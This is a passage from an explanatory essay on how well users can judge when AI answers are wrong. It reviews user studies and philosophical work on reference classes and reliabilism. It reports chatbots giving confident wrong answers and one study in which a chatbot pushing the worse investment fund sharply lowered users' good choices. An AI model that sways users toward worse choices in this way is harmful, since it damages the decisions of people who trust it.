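| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

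The users were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were wrong. The model's internal numbers contained useful information about this, but its text conveyed little of it.

Users were also too confident on average on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally, which lowered the models' accuracy to between 50% and 63%. A participant who knew roughly how accurate these models usually were would have looked overconfident on this set, because she would have been applying the rate for one class of questions to another. Someone who relies on a published accuracy figure does the same. The selection does not explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

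Participants could not make up for this with their own knowledge. They also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

These models are now old, but recent findings are similar. In experiments on what they call "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether a chatbot's advice was right. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment, with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If following the advice counts as high confidence and overriding it as low, those rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.56. The comparison with the table is rough, because following advice is not the same as rating it, but it shows no sign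 of improvement.

Wrong advice can harm novices more than right advice helps them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

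### Questions chosen because the model fails

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues worked with Boston Consulting Group to find out how professionals cope with a task that looks suitable for AI but isn't. They gave 758 of the firm's consultants realistic work and let some of them use GPT-4 (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). About half of the 758 developed a new shoe, from first ideas to marketing. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better answers.

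The other 373 consultants worked on a business case in which they had to recommend the brand with the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The designers had tried out versions of the case until GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and materials. Of the consultants working alone, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4.

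The consultants were capable, the work was familiar, and their results could affect their bonuses, but they still could not tell that the brand case was beyond GPT-4's abilities. However, the experiment used a model from April 2023 and only one such case, which the designers picked because the model failed on it. The 14-point fall therefore does not measure how often GPT-4 would mislead a consultant in a normal week. A current model might well solve the same case, but that would not help anyone guess which cases it gets wrong.

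Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used only questions that their model almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the others worked alone.

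In the first experiment, people working alone declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people working alone got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI access got 9.2%. IBM's account of the study applies these two figures to all conditions, but they exclude the groups that could win or lose money. Since people with AI access answered more questions and got fewer right, some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

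The first experiment to compare groups with and without money at stake also measured confidence. With no money at stake, people working alone reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence matched their results on average. People with AI access reported an average confidence of 75.9 and got 10% right.

The study does not measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be bad. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. No one yet knows whether "I don't know" answers would fall by as much if the advice were usually correct, in which case answering more often would be sensible.

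AI advice can also mislead people when they could check it by thinking about it, which was not possible with the obscure film details. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers, who were paid to persuade, moved choices significantly less. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's, with its interest disclosed, did not weaken its influence.

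### Unfamiliar cases

Users could protect themselves by relying on an AI less when their case is unusual. Researchers studied this with simpler prediction software before chatbots became common. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, examined how people rely on a model under covariate shift, where new cases differ from those in the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave people interactive explanations. People found the AI's help more useful with these explanations, but their performance improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases.

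The film experiments come close to testing this with a modern chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that online text seldom mentions, so a model trained mostly on such text was unlikely to have learned them. A participant might have suspected this when asked about the colour of a turtle in a little-known animated film. Yet when the AI was optional and no money was at stake, people consulted it on about 5.4 of the six questions in one experiment and 5.3 in another. These figures show that people can rely very heavily on AI even for unusual questions. The experiments included no familiar questions for comparison, so they don't show whether reliance rises or falls as questions become more unusual.

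People turn to an AI when they don't know enough themselves, which tends to happen on obscure subjects. Models also tend to do worse on subjects that people have written little about. Users are therefore likely to depend most on an AI's answers, and be least able to check them, where the model had the least training data.

### Do training, expertise and feedback help?

Some of the consultants with GPT-4 also received videos and documents on how to prompt it well. Of these, 60% got the brand case right, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone. The difference is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), so the training may not have done harm, but it clearly did not protect them from the model's errors. It taught people how to get more out of the model but not where the model fails. Teaching them about its failures might work better, which Marcoccia and colleagues list as a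 question for future research.

Expertise helps people catch an AI's errors if they apply what they know. Most consultants could solve the brand case without AI, so they had the knowledge they needed. But those with GPT-4 spent 18% less time on the case, or 30% less if they had also had the training, which suggests that many accepted a draft they could have corrected. A layperson asking about a drug dose doesn't have the knowledge to correct the answer.

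Money made people somewhat more careful. In three of the film experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among those with AI access, payment raised the share of right answers from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. Paid participants also asked for advice less often when they had the choice. But even when paid, people with AI access did worse than people working alone, who got between 27% and 33% right. In the first of these experiments, the average participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for the average participant without it.

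These participants did not find out after each question whether they had been right. Such feedback should help, but ordinary users seldom get it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that obvious errors are easy to catch, while false answers that sound convincing go unnoticed. A user who judges by the errors she has noticed will therefore overestimate the system's reliability. It also takes longer to learn where a more reliable system fails. If the system is right 97% of the time, a user who checks every one of a hundred answers will find about three errors, too few to show which of many subjects it is weak in.

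### Which cues are worth using

Without feedback, a user has to go by the answer itself, and its most visible features are poor guides to whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations while keeping the answers the same. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident after reading longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with no explanation.

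A good argument is no more reliable as a sign that an answer is right. Graders who did not know the solution to the brand case scored the consultants' recommendations for coherence and persuasiveness on a scale of 1 to 10. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored between 1.4 and 1.8 points higher than those without it. Before chatbots, a careful argument was some evidence that its writer had thought the problem through, but it is much weaker evidence when a model can produce an equally polished case for the wrong brand.

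Expressions of doubt can be useful, but only if they reflect the model's actual confidence. Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure". The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, users' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful is not enough to find a better one. In an ordinary chat, users cannot tell whether the developer has tied the wording to the model's confidence. Developers can also calculate and display a confidence score, but this raises other difficulties.

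How consistently a model answers a repeated question does indicate its reliability to some extent. Researchers measure this with semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. That is far better than people managed by reading, but it still misses many errors. In a scenario from the same paper, using such a signal to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the correct answers.

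The woman can do a crude version of this by asking the assistant her question several times, each time in a new conversation and slightly different words. If the doses differ and her rewording didn't change the question, at least one is wrong, and she should be less confident in all of them. If the doses agree, she learns less, because they could all be wrong. GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer to the car wash question ten times out of ten.

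## Is there a correct rule for choosing the reference class?

The woman asking about painkillers can choose among five success rates, from 93% for all test questions to 60% for the ten most like hers. Philosophers have been looking for a rule to settle such choices since the nineteenth century. When applied to her five rates, the best-known rules mostly give a figure near 75%, the rate for dose questions in a layperson's words. The rules fail when a case belongs to two overlapping classes and nobody has figures for the overlap.

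### The narrowest class

The English logician John Venn set out the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (first edition 1866). He noted that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and asked what to advise an Englishman with tuberculosis.

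Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of science, gave the classic answer in 1949: use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, breaks this into two principles. Let c be the case, R a class that contains it, and T the class of cases with the outcome of interest, here a correct answer. The frequency of T in R gives a reason to adopt the same number as the probability for c:

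$$c \in R \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{freq}(T \mid R) = u \quad \Rightarrow \quad \mathrm{PROB}(c \in T) = u$$

That reason no longer holds if c also belongs to a narrower class within R that has a different frequency. The 75% for lay-worded dose questions therefore replaces both the 88% for dose questions and the 80% for lay-worded questions.

*The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz 2023) cites proofs that the narrowest class gives the most accurate predictions. The table illustrates this. The error of a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A user with a credence of 0.93 in every answer has an average error of 0.0651, while a user with a credence of 0.96 for professional wording and 0.80 for lay wording has an average error of 0.0609.

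This advantage depends on knowing the rates. A rate estimated from ten results is typically off by about 15 percentage points. Suppose 75% is exactly right for lay-worded dose questions in general. The rate from the ten kidney questions is then the better guide, on average, only if the true kidney rate is below about 59% or above about 86%. The answer Reichenbach's rule gives therefore depends on what counts as "reliable". It gives 60% if ten results are enough and 75% if they aren't, and Reichenbach set no minimum number of results. According to Buchholz, Hájek thinks no sample size could make "reliable" precise, while Buchholz considers sample size an important part of reliability.

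A narrow class can also be worthless for reasons unrelated to sample size. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg noticed in 1961 that one can construct a class to give almost any result. For example, one could group the woman's question with all the lay-worded dose questions that the assistant got wrong. This class is narrower than the class of all lay-worded dose questions and includes her question, but its success rate is close to zero. Under Reichenbach's rule, she should disbelieve the answer.

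Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock responded with restrictions that exclude classes defined by an "or". *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) objects that this also excludes useful classes. In its example, the inherited disease Tay-Sachs affects 2% of babies in a population of Jews of east-European extraction and French-Canadians from one area. Under the restrictions, a doctor who has only this combined figure could not use it for a baby from either group. Kyburg conceded that the restrictions do not exclude every artificial class.

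### The broadest class that further detail would not change

Wesley Salmon, another American philosopher, proposed a reason to stop narrowing. Within a class A, a property C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

Salmon advised dividing the class by every property known to be relevant and by no others, then using the broadest class that no such property divides further. He called such a class homogeneous. Under this rule, nobody should sort the questions by first letter, because that would leave fewer questions in each class without improving the estimate.

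It is hard to tell whether a property is relevant. Taken literally, the formula makes almost every property relevant, because almost any way of splitting 10,000 results gives two slightly different rates. One could ignore differences that chance might easily produce, but then the woman's answer depends on the cut-off. Among lay-worded questions, the assistant got 75% of the dose questions right and 80.6% of the others. Chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Under the usual 5% cut-off, the subject is irrelevant once the wording is known, so she should use 80%, the rate for all lay-worded questions, but under a 10% cut-off she should use 75%.

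The kidney questions are even less clear. The assistant got 60% of them right, against 76% of the other lay-worded dose questions, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in four. Kidney disease affects how much painkiller the father can take, but ten results are too few to tell whether it also affects how often the assistant is right. Salmon distinguished a class that is homogeneous as far as anyone knows from one that really is, and she can only ever have the first kind.

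In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng borrowed a more systematic version of this test from statistics. His main example is the trial of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at Kennedy Airport in New York in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. To sentence him, the court needed to know how much he had carried over eight trips. The estimate relied on data from 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Nobody had a principled reason for using that class instead of all smugglers at the airport, or smugglers in general. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on a bridge, so he belonged to that class too.

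Cheng treats each way of classifying cases as a statistical model and prefers the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, usually written

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

where k is the number of separate rates in the model and L̂ is the probability of the observed results under the best-fitting rates. A finer classification always fits at least as well, but each extra rate costs 2 points. Separating dose questions from other lay-worded questions improves the fit by 3.3 points, which is worth the cost. Separating the kidney questions from the other dose questions improves it by only 1.1, which is not. The woman should therefore use 75%.

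This sets an explicit penalty for narrowness, which Reichenbach and Salmon never did. But the estimate can change abruptly. If there had been twenty kidney questions with twelve right, separating them would have been justified despite the penalty, and her figure would have dropped from 75% to 60%. Statisticians also disagree about how large the penalty should be. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, would impose a penalty of about 7.6 points for dividing the 2,000 lay-worded questions and would keep them together, at 80%.

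### Conflicting and imprecise statistics

Kyburg's own theory deals with scarce data by using ranges instead of single rates. Bacchus and colleagues illustrate it with a magpie called Tweety. In their example, we know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. Reichenbach's rule would favour the magpie range, which is almost useless. Kyburg's strength rule favours the bird range, because it is more precise and the magpie range doesn't contradict it.

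*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) turned Kyburg's rules into a program. Two classes agree if the frequency range for one lies inside the range for the other, and the class with the more precise range is then better. Otherwise they conflict, and a narrower class overrides a broader one that contains it. If neither contains the other, neither is usable.

These rules work well on the medical table. The range for the ten kidney questions, 31% to 83%, contains the range for lay-worded dose questions, 69% to 80%, so the two agree and the more precise range is better. The range for lay-worded dose questions conflicts with the ranges for three broader classes (all questions, dose questions, and lay-worded questions), but it overrides them because its class is narrower. The woman's probability is therefore between 69% and 80%. This range shows uncertainty that a single figure would hide,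 and she does not have to decide whether ten results are enough.

She still has to decide how wide to make the ranges. With 80% intervals instead of 95%, the kidney range shrinks to 40% to 77%, and the range for lay-worded dose questions becomes 71% to 79%. Neither range now contains the other, so they conflict and the kidney class overrides the broader one. Her range becomes 40% to 77%, so lowering the confidence level has made her answer less precise. Thorn also objects that Kyburg's test for conflict is too permissive and sometimes leaves a broad class in use when a narrower one should have overridden it.

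### Two classes and no figure for their overlap

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case, from 1977, is the standard example of a verdict based on statistics alone. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence against him. The probability that he gatecrashed is 0.501, which is enough for a court that requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people think he should not lose the case. The same evidence would succeed against every spectator, and *The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence* (2015) points out that once 502 of them have lost, at least one must be innocent.

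Deciding whether to find someone liable is different from estimating how probable his guilt is. Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, suggests that how much support we need to accept a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. But even the probability becomes uncertain once we know more about the defendant. In Bolinger's version of the gatecrasher case, the defendant is a Canadian former boy scout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the Canadians in the crowd gatecrashed and 20% of the former boy scouts did, and that nobody counted the people who were both. He belongs to both classes, and neither is narrower than the other.

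Reichenbach's advice for such cases was to make no judgement. Kyburg's rules, as Bacchus and colleagues apply them, are no more helpful. Their example is Fred, a heavy smoker with high cholesterol. If a doctor's only statistic is that 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, Fred's probability of getting it is 0.15. If the doctor then learns that 9% of heavy smokers get it, the two figures conflict and Fred's probability becomes "somewhere between 0 and 1", so relevant new information has left the doctor with no estimate.

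Thorn finds it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6 when the rates in two such classes are 40% and 60% and no other relevant frequencies are available. The medical table shows how this inference can fail. Suppose the developer had published the rates for dose questions (88%) and lay-worded questions (80%), but no separate figure for the 200 questions that are both. The woman would conclude that the probability that the answer to her question is right lies between 0.80 and 0.88. The actual rate for those 200 questions is 75%, below both published rates. The published rates are compatible with anywhere from 80 to all 200 of those answers being right.

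Her mistake would be to ignore the overall rate. The assistant gets 93% of all questions right, so both dose questions and lay wording are signs of trouble, and a question with both features is likely to be worse than a question with one. If the two features are independent among right answers and also among wrong ones, the odds of a right answer are

$$\frac{0.88}{0.12} \times \frac{0.80}{0.20} \div \frac{0.93}{0.07} \approx 2.2$$

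or a probability of 69%. Like the real figure of 75%, this is below both published rates, but it is about six points too low. It also depends on an assumption about the overlap that only data from the overlap could check.

Loui offers a way to combine two classes within Kyburg's system. Imagine drawing one question from each class and keeping only the pairs in which the assistant got both right or both wrong. With success rates x and y, the share of those pairs that are both right is

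$$\frac{xy}{xy + (1-x)(1-y)}$$

Loui's formula gives 97% for 88% and 80%, so the same two published rates give 69% or 97%, depending on the method. The formula leaves out the overall rate, which amounts to assuming it is 50%, so two rates above 50% reinforce each other. For Fred, the formula gives a probability of heart disease of under 2%, as if smoking and high cholesterol protected him from it. If the doctor had known that 5% of people in general get heart disease, the calculation with odds would have given 25%.

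### Does the problem depend on what probability means?

Critics long treated the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek argues that the problem also affects the other main interpretations of probability. On the classical view, probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, which depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical view, probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, which depends on what one includes in the evidence and the language one uses to describe that evidence. On the propensity view, probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, which depends on how one describes the set-up.

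Subjectivists treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Subjectivists who accept any consistent set of beliefs need no reference class, but Hájek objects that such a theory cannot explain why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. If subjectivists require beliefs to fit the known frequencies, they must say which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a credence leaves open which objective facts should constrain it.

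Hájek separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version is whether there is a single true probability that the assistant's answer is right. The epistemological version is which statistics someone should use when forming a belief about it. He responds to the metaphysical version by treating conditional probabilities as basic. There is a probability that the answer is right given that it concerns a dose, and another given that it concerns a dose and has lay wording, but there need not also be an unconditional probability that it is right.

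The probability that a chatbot answers correctly also depends on the reference class, even though the chatbot chooses its words partly at random. GPT-5 was right about the car wash in seven runs out of ten, but the long-run rate for that exact prompt depends on what else stays fixed, such as the settings and the earlier conversation. If one also fixes the random numbers the software draws, the answer is usually the same every time and the probability is 0 or 1. Even if the long-run rate for her exact prompt were the true probability, the woman wouldn't know it. Hájek's response doesn't solve this epistemological problem.

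### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians would say that she should start from a prior and update it on everything she knows, instead of choosing a class. The prior is a probability distribution that expresses her beliefs before she sees the relevant results. The broader classes supply the prior, and the results for her narrowest class then count for more when there are more of them.

The usual calculation treats the prior as if it were extra test questions. If k of n answers in the narrow class were right, and the prior is a rate p₀ worth m questions, the estimate is

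$$\frac{k + m\,p_0}{n + m}$$

This method is called shrinkage. If the 75% rate is the prior for the kidney questions and counts as 40 questions, the estimate is (6 + 30) / 50, or 72%, with a 95% range from just under 60% to a little over 80%. The woman no longer has to either rely on the ten kidney results alone or ignore them. As more kidney results come in, her estimate moves towards the kidney rate without the sudden jumps of the Akaike criterion.

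Counting the prior as 40 questions assumes that accuracy on most diseases is within about seven points of 75%. A statistician could estimate how much accuracy varies among diseases from the other diseases in the test, if there were enough questions on each. If the prior counted as 10 questions, the estimate would be 67.5%, and if it counted as 200, it would be 74%.

The choice of broader class matters more. Suppose again that the woman has only the ten results about kidney disease, and no figure for lay-worded dose questions in general. She then has to shrink her estimate towards some other figure.

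| Prior, worth 40 questions | Estimate for the kidney questions |
|---|---|
| Lay-worded dose questions, if she had the figure (75%) | 72% |
| Lay-worded questions (80%) | 76% |
| Dose questions (88%) | 82% |
| All questions (93%) | 86% |
| Dose and lay wording combined by odds (69%) | 67% |

The formula doesn't determine which of these she should use, so she still has to choose a reference class when she chooses a prior. Loui made the same point with baseball, arguing that choosing a sample is choosing a reference class. A Bayesian who wants to predict a New York Mets game can update on the team's home games, the home games that a certain pitcher starts, or the games in which a certain batter plays. There may be no games that meet all three conditions.

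The Bayesian approach still improves on the older rules because it gives an answer for overlapping classes and lets people inspect the assumptions behind it. Some of the priors in the table are easier to defend than others. The overall rate ignores known differences, and the dose rate ignores the wording, which has a larger effect. The combined figure uses all three published rates, but it assumes that neither feature changes the effect of the other. The choice of prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data. With 1,000 kidney questions and 600 right answers, every prior in the table would give about 61%. But each further detail, such as the father's age or his other medicines, would again leave her with only a handful of results.

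Bacchus and colleagues tried to remove the choice of prior. In their random-worlds method, one assumes a very large population, lists every possible world that a formal language can describe, treats these worlds as equally likely, and discards those that conflict with what one knows. The credence in a claim is the share of the remaining worlds in which it is true. The method agrees with Reichenbach's rule in simple cases and still gives an answer when classes conflict. But as Thorn notes of a similar approach, the answer depends on how one represents the information, so two people who know the same facts but describe them in different vocabularies can get different credences.

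### Could a neural network find the right class?

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, which learn to predict outcomes from large sets of examples, overcome some instances of the reference class problem. He claims this only for predictions where the goal is a correct answer, such as "this image shows a cat", and not for assigning a probability to a single case.

Buchholz treats each feature in the data as a property that defines a class. An image has a feature for every pixel, so it belongs to an extremely narrow class, and a large number of images makes the statistics reliable. An ordinary statistical model with so many features would overfit, matching accidents in its training examples and predicting new cases badly. Many deep networks, however, fit their training examples perfectly and still predict new ones well. Buchholz explains this by arguing that training keeps reducing error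 until the network uses every relevant feature, while a tendency towards simple solutions removes the irrelevant ones. The resulting class would be both narrow and homogeneous, a combination that Reichenbach and Salmon wanted but could not have.

This is partly convincing. A network trained on the full wording of thousands of questions, with an assistant's answer to each marked right or wrong, might pick up signs of a likely error that nobody would have thought to list in a table. But a perfect fit to the training examples does not show that the network uses every relevant feature. When there are more features than examples, many different rules fit perfectly, including some that rely on irrelevant features. Good predictions on new examples are better evidence, but they show only that the network works on average for cases like those in the test, and the woman's case may be different. Buchholz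 himself warns that training can stop at a poor solution and that slight changes to the input can fool some networks.

The woman also needs a probability, which is the version Buchholz sets aside. A network can be good at sorting right answers from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, notes that very large models in particular often need a separate correction before their probabilities match the observed frequencies. He also notes that two models with the same data, the same inputs and the same average error can give different predictions for one case. If one network gave her answer a probability of 0.85 and an equally accurate one gave it 0.65, she would be choosing between networks instead of classes. (Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert have a result that limits such disagreements, but it concerns large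 numbers of predictions.)

### Is it really a problem?

Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the situation and a way of turning that description into a number. When Angelina Jolie's doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, they presumably described her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. The number was useful, but it depended on that description, and other doctors could have used a different one without making a mistake.

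The test of a method is calibration on some set of cases. Höltgen defines this more broadly than usual. If pᵢ is the probability given to case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the method is calibrated on a set when

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

so that the probabilities add up to the number of events. A credence of 0.93 passes this test over all 10,000 questions, and a credence of 0.75 passes it over the 200 lay-worded dose questions. Neither is *the* probability, and people should choose the method that promises to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

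Höltgen also explains that those should be cases with equal stakes. Calibration shows how many answers will be wrong but not which ones, so it is most useful when every error is equally serious. He proves that someone whose predictions are calibrated on sets of cases with equal stakes can work out her total gains and losses in advance, and that choosing the option with the highest expected value then brings the highest total. A telephone helpline that passed on the assistant's answers to thousands of lay callers asking about doses could therefore reasonably use 75%, as long as mistakes about different doses were about equally serious.

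This makes the problem much less puzzling, and it may be all the helpline needs. The helpline must still assume that future callers will resemble past ones. Höltgen supports such assumptions by limiting how many samples could be misleading. If a method's probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on average over a whole population, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases would show an error below five points. With 500 cases, that limit falls to about 0.4%.

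The woman has one question, which belongs to every set in the table, and she cares about her father, not the total for any set. For her, choosing the "cases of interest" is the same as choosing a reference class. Höltgen accepts that nobody can count on calibration over a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment. He thinks a good record still gives some reason to trust a single prediction, but that it may be sensible to be more cautious than when many similar decisions will average out.

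## Does justified trust depend on overall reliability or on reliability near the case?

A rule for choosing a reference class gives the woman a number to use as her credence that the dose is correct. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, ask instead whether she is justified if she believes the dose is correct because the assistant named it. According to reliabilism, that depends on whether she formed the belief in a reliable way. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, though one with well-known problems. One is that reliabilists have to decide whether "reliable" refers to the assistant's 93% rate on all questions or to its much lower rate on questions like hers.

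### Process reliabilism and the generality problem

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) proposed process reliabilism, the best-known version of reliabilism. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually do, while wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to error. Justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, because hasty looks at distant things are more often wrong. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, and he set no minimum rate of true beliefs because he thought our ordinary idea of justification was too vague to supply one.

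Only a repeatable type of process can have a success rate, but the woman reads one answer and forms one belief. Calling this 93% reliable means treating it as an instance of a type, such as "believing the assistant". But it is also an instance of "believing the assistant about doses" and of "believing what one reads on a screen".

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) made this the central objection to the theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that leads her to believe it is a maple belongs to several types, including vision, judging trees by their leaves, and classifying trees behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types have very different success rates, so we can't use reliabilism to judge whether Smith's belief is justified until somebody specifies which type counts. Conee and Feldman require a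 general principle for choosing the type. If philosophers pick it case by case to get the verdict they want, calling it "the relevant type" explains no more than saying that a horse won its race because it was "the suitable type" of horse.

Rejecting reliabilism may not remove the difficulty. In *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, Bishop argues that it also arises for anyone who defends a belief by citing the reliability of their method, since that method belongs to many types. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes that Bishop's examples create this problem for every theory. But the woman is in the situation Bishop describes, because the assistant's reliability is her only reason for believing its answer about the dose.

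### Buijsman's argument for measuring locally

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* uses "global reliability" for a process's reliability across all or many of its uses. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that AI shows why reliabilists need a more local measure. He considers a user who sees only a system's output, cannot check it, and simply believes it. His argument has four steps:

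1. AI systems are unreliable over all possible inputs.
2. Some beliefs that people base on AI output are nevertheless justified.
3. The acceptable accounts of process types treat "believing the system" as a single type and do not divide it into reliable and unreliable parts.
4. Reliabilists must therefore measure reliability over only some of the inputs.

Software that labels photographs illustrates the first step. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, and the software will usually label them anyway. It can also fail on realistic pictures. In one test that Buijsman cites, a system recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of all possible poses wrong, and it mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet these failures don't seem to rule out justified belief in such software's label for an ordinary photograph.

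A reliabilist could answer that static and overturned buses should not count. Conee and Feldman borrow the philosopher William Alston's definition, on which a process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths in situations "of the sort we typically encounter". With its 93%, the medical assistant might well pass this test, so the first step gives no reason to measure its reliability more narrowly.

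Buijsman's example of gender classification is stronger because the errors occur on typical inputs. He cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that classifies people as men or women from photographs. Accuracy was around 99% for white men and as low as 65.3% for other groups. All of these were normal faces, and people used the software on the whole population. If only the overall rate counts, a user is equally justified in believing the result for every face. Buijsman finds it more plausible that she is justified when the photograph shows a white man and not when it shows someone from a group the software often misclassifies.

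The third step is needed because one could get the same result by narrowing the type. Instead of measuring "believing the software" over some faces only, one could say that the relevant process is "believing the software about white men's faces". Buijsman grants that this would work in theory, but argues that the existing accounts of process types do not support it:

- Juan Comesaña defines the type by the evidence for the belief. The user's evidence is always that the software says so, whichever face it has analysed. (Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that Comesaña's account fails in any case.)
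- Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson define it by how people ordinarily describe the process. Jönsson found that people use broad terms such as "seeing" or "hearing", so they would probably say that she believes it "because the AI says so".
- Jack Lyons defines it by the steps in the believer's own thinking and by whatever systematically alters them. A user who does not know that some faces are harder for the software thinks in the same way about all of them.

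James Beebe's account does yield narrower types. He divides a process by every factor that is statistically relevant to its success, much as Salmon divided reference classes, and this would separate the faces. But other philosophers have objected that the division continues until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones, so that every true belief is justified and no false belief is. Kyburg's artificial class of wrong answers raised the same problem for the narrowest-class rule.

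Buijsman's argument gives reliabilists good reason to look at something narrower than the overall rate, but it does not yet settle how narrow. Measuring a broad process over a few cases gives the same fraction as measuring a narrow process that covers only those cases, so he still has to say which cases to include.

### Which cases are similar enough?

One candidate is the set of normal circumstances, which the philosopher Peter Graham proposed for belief-forming processes in general. Buijsman doubts that this works for AI. If the training data define what is normal, a stop sign with some tape on it may count as abnormal just because the data didn't include one. If the designers' intentions define it, users would not be justified in relying on GPT-3, an early large language model, for the tasks it did unexpectedly well.

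He instead proposes counting only cases where the input is similar to the actual input and the belief has similar content. He also requires that the system's reliability over these cases be no accident, for example because its developers trained it on such cases.

For similarity of input, Buijsman suggests a distance measure of the kind that computer scientists use. One of his examples adds up the differences between two cases, feature by feature:

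$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Here x_k is the value of feature k, such as age, and MAD_k is the median distance of that feature from its median in some population. Dividing by MAD_k stops features with large values, such as income, from outweighing the others.

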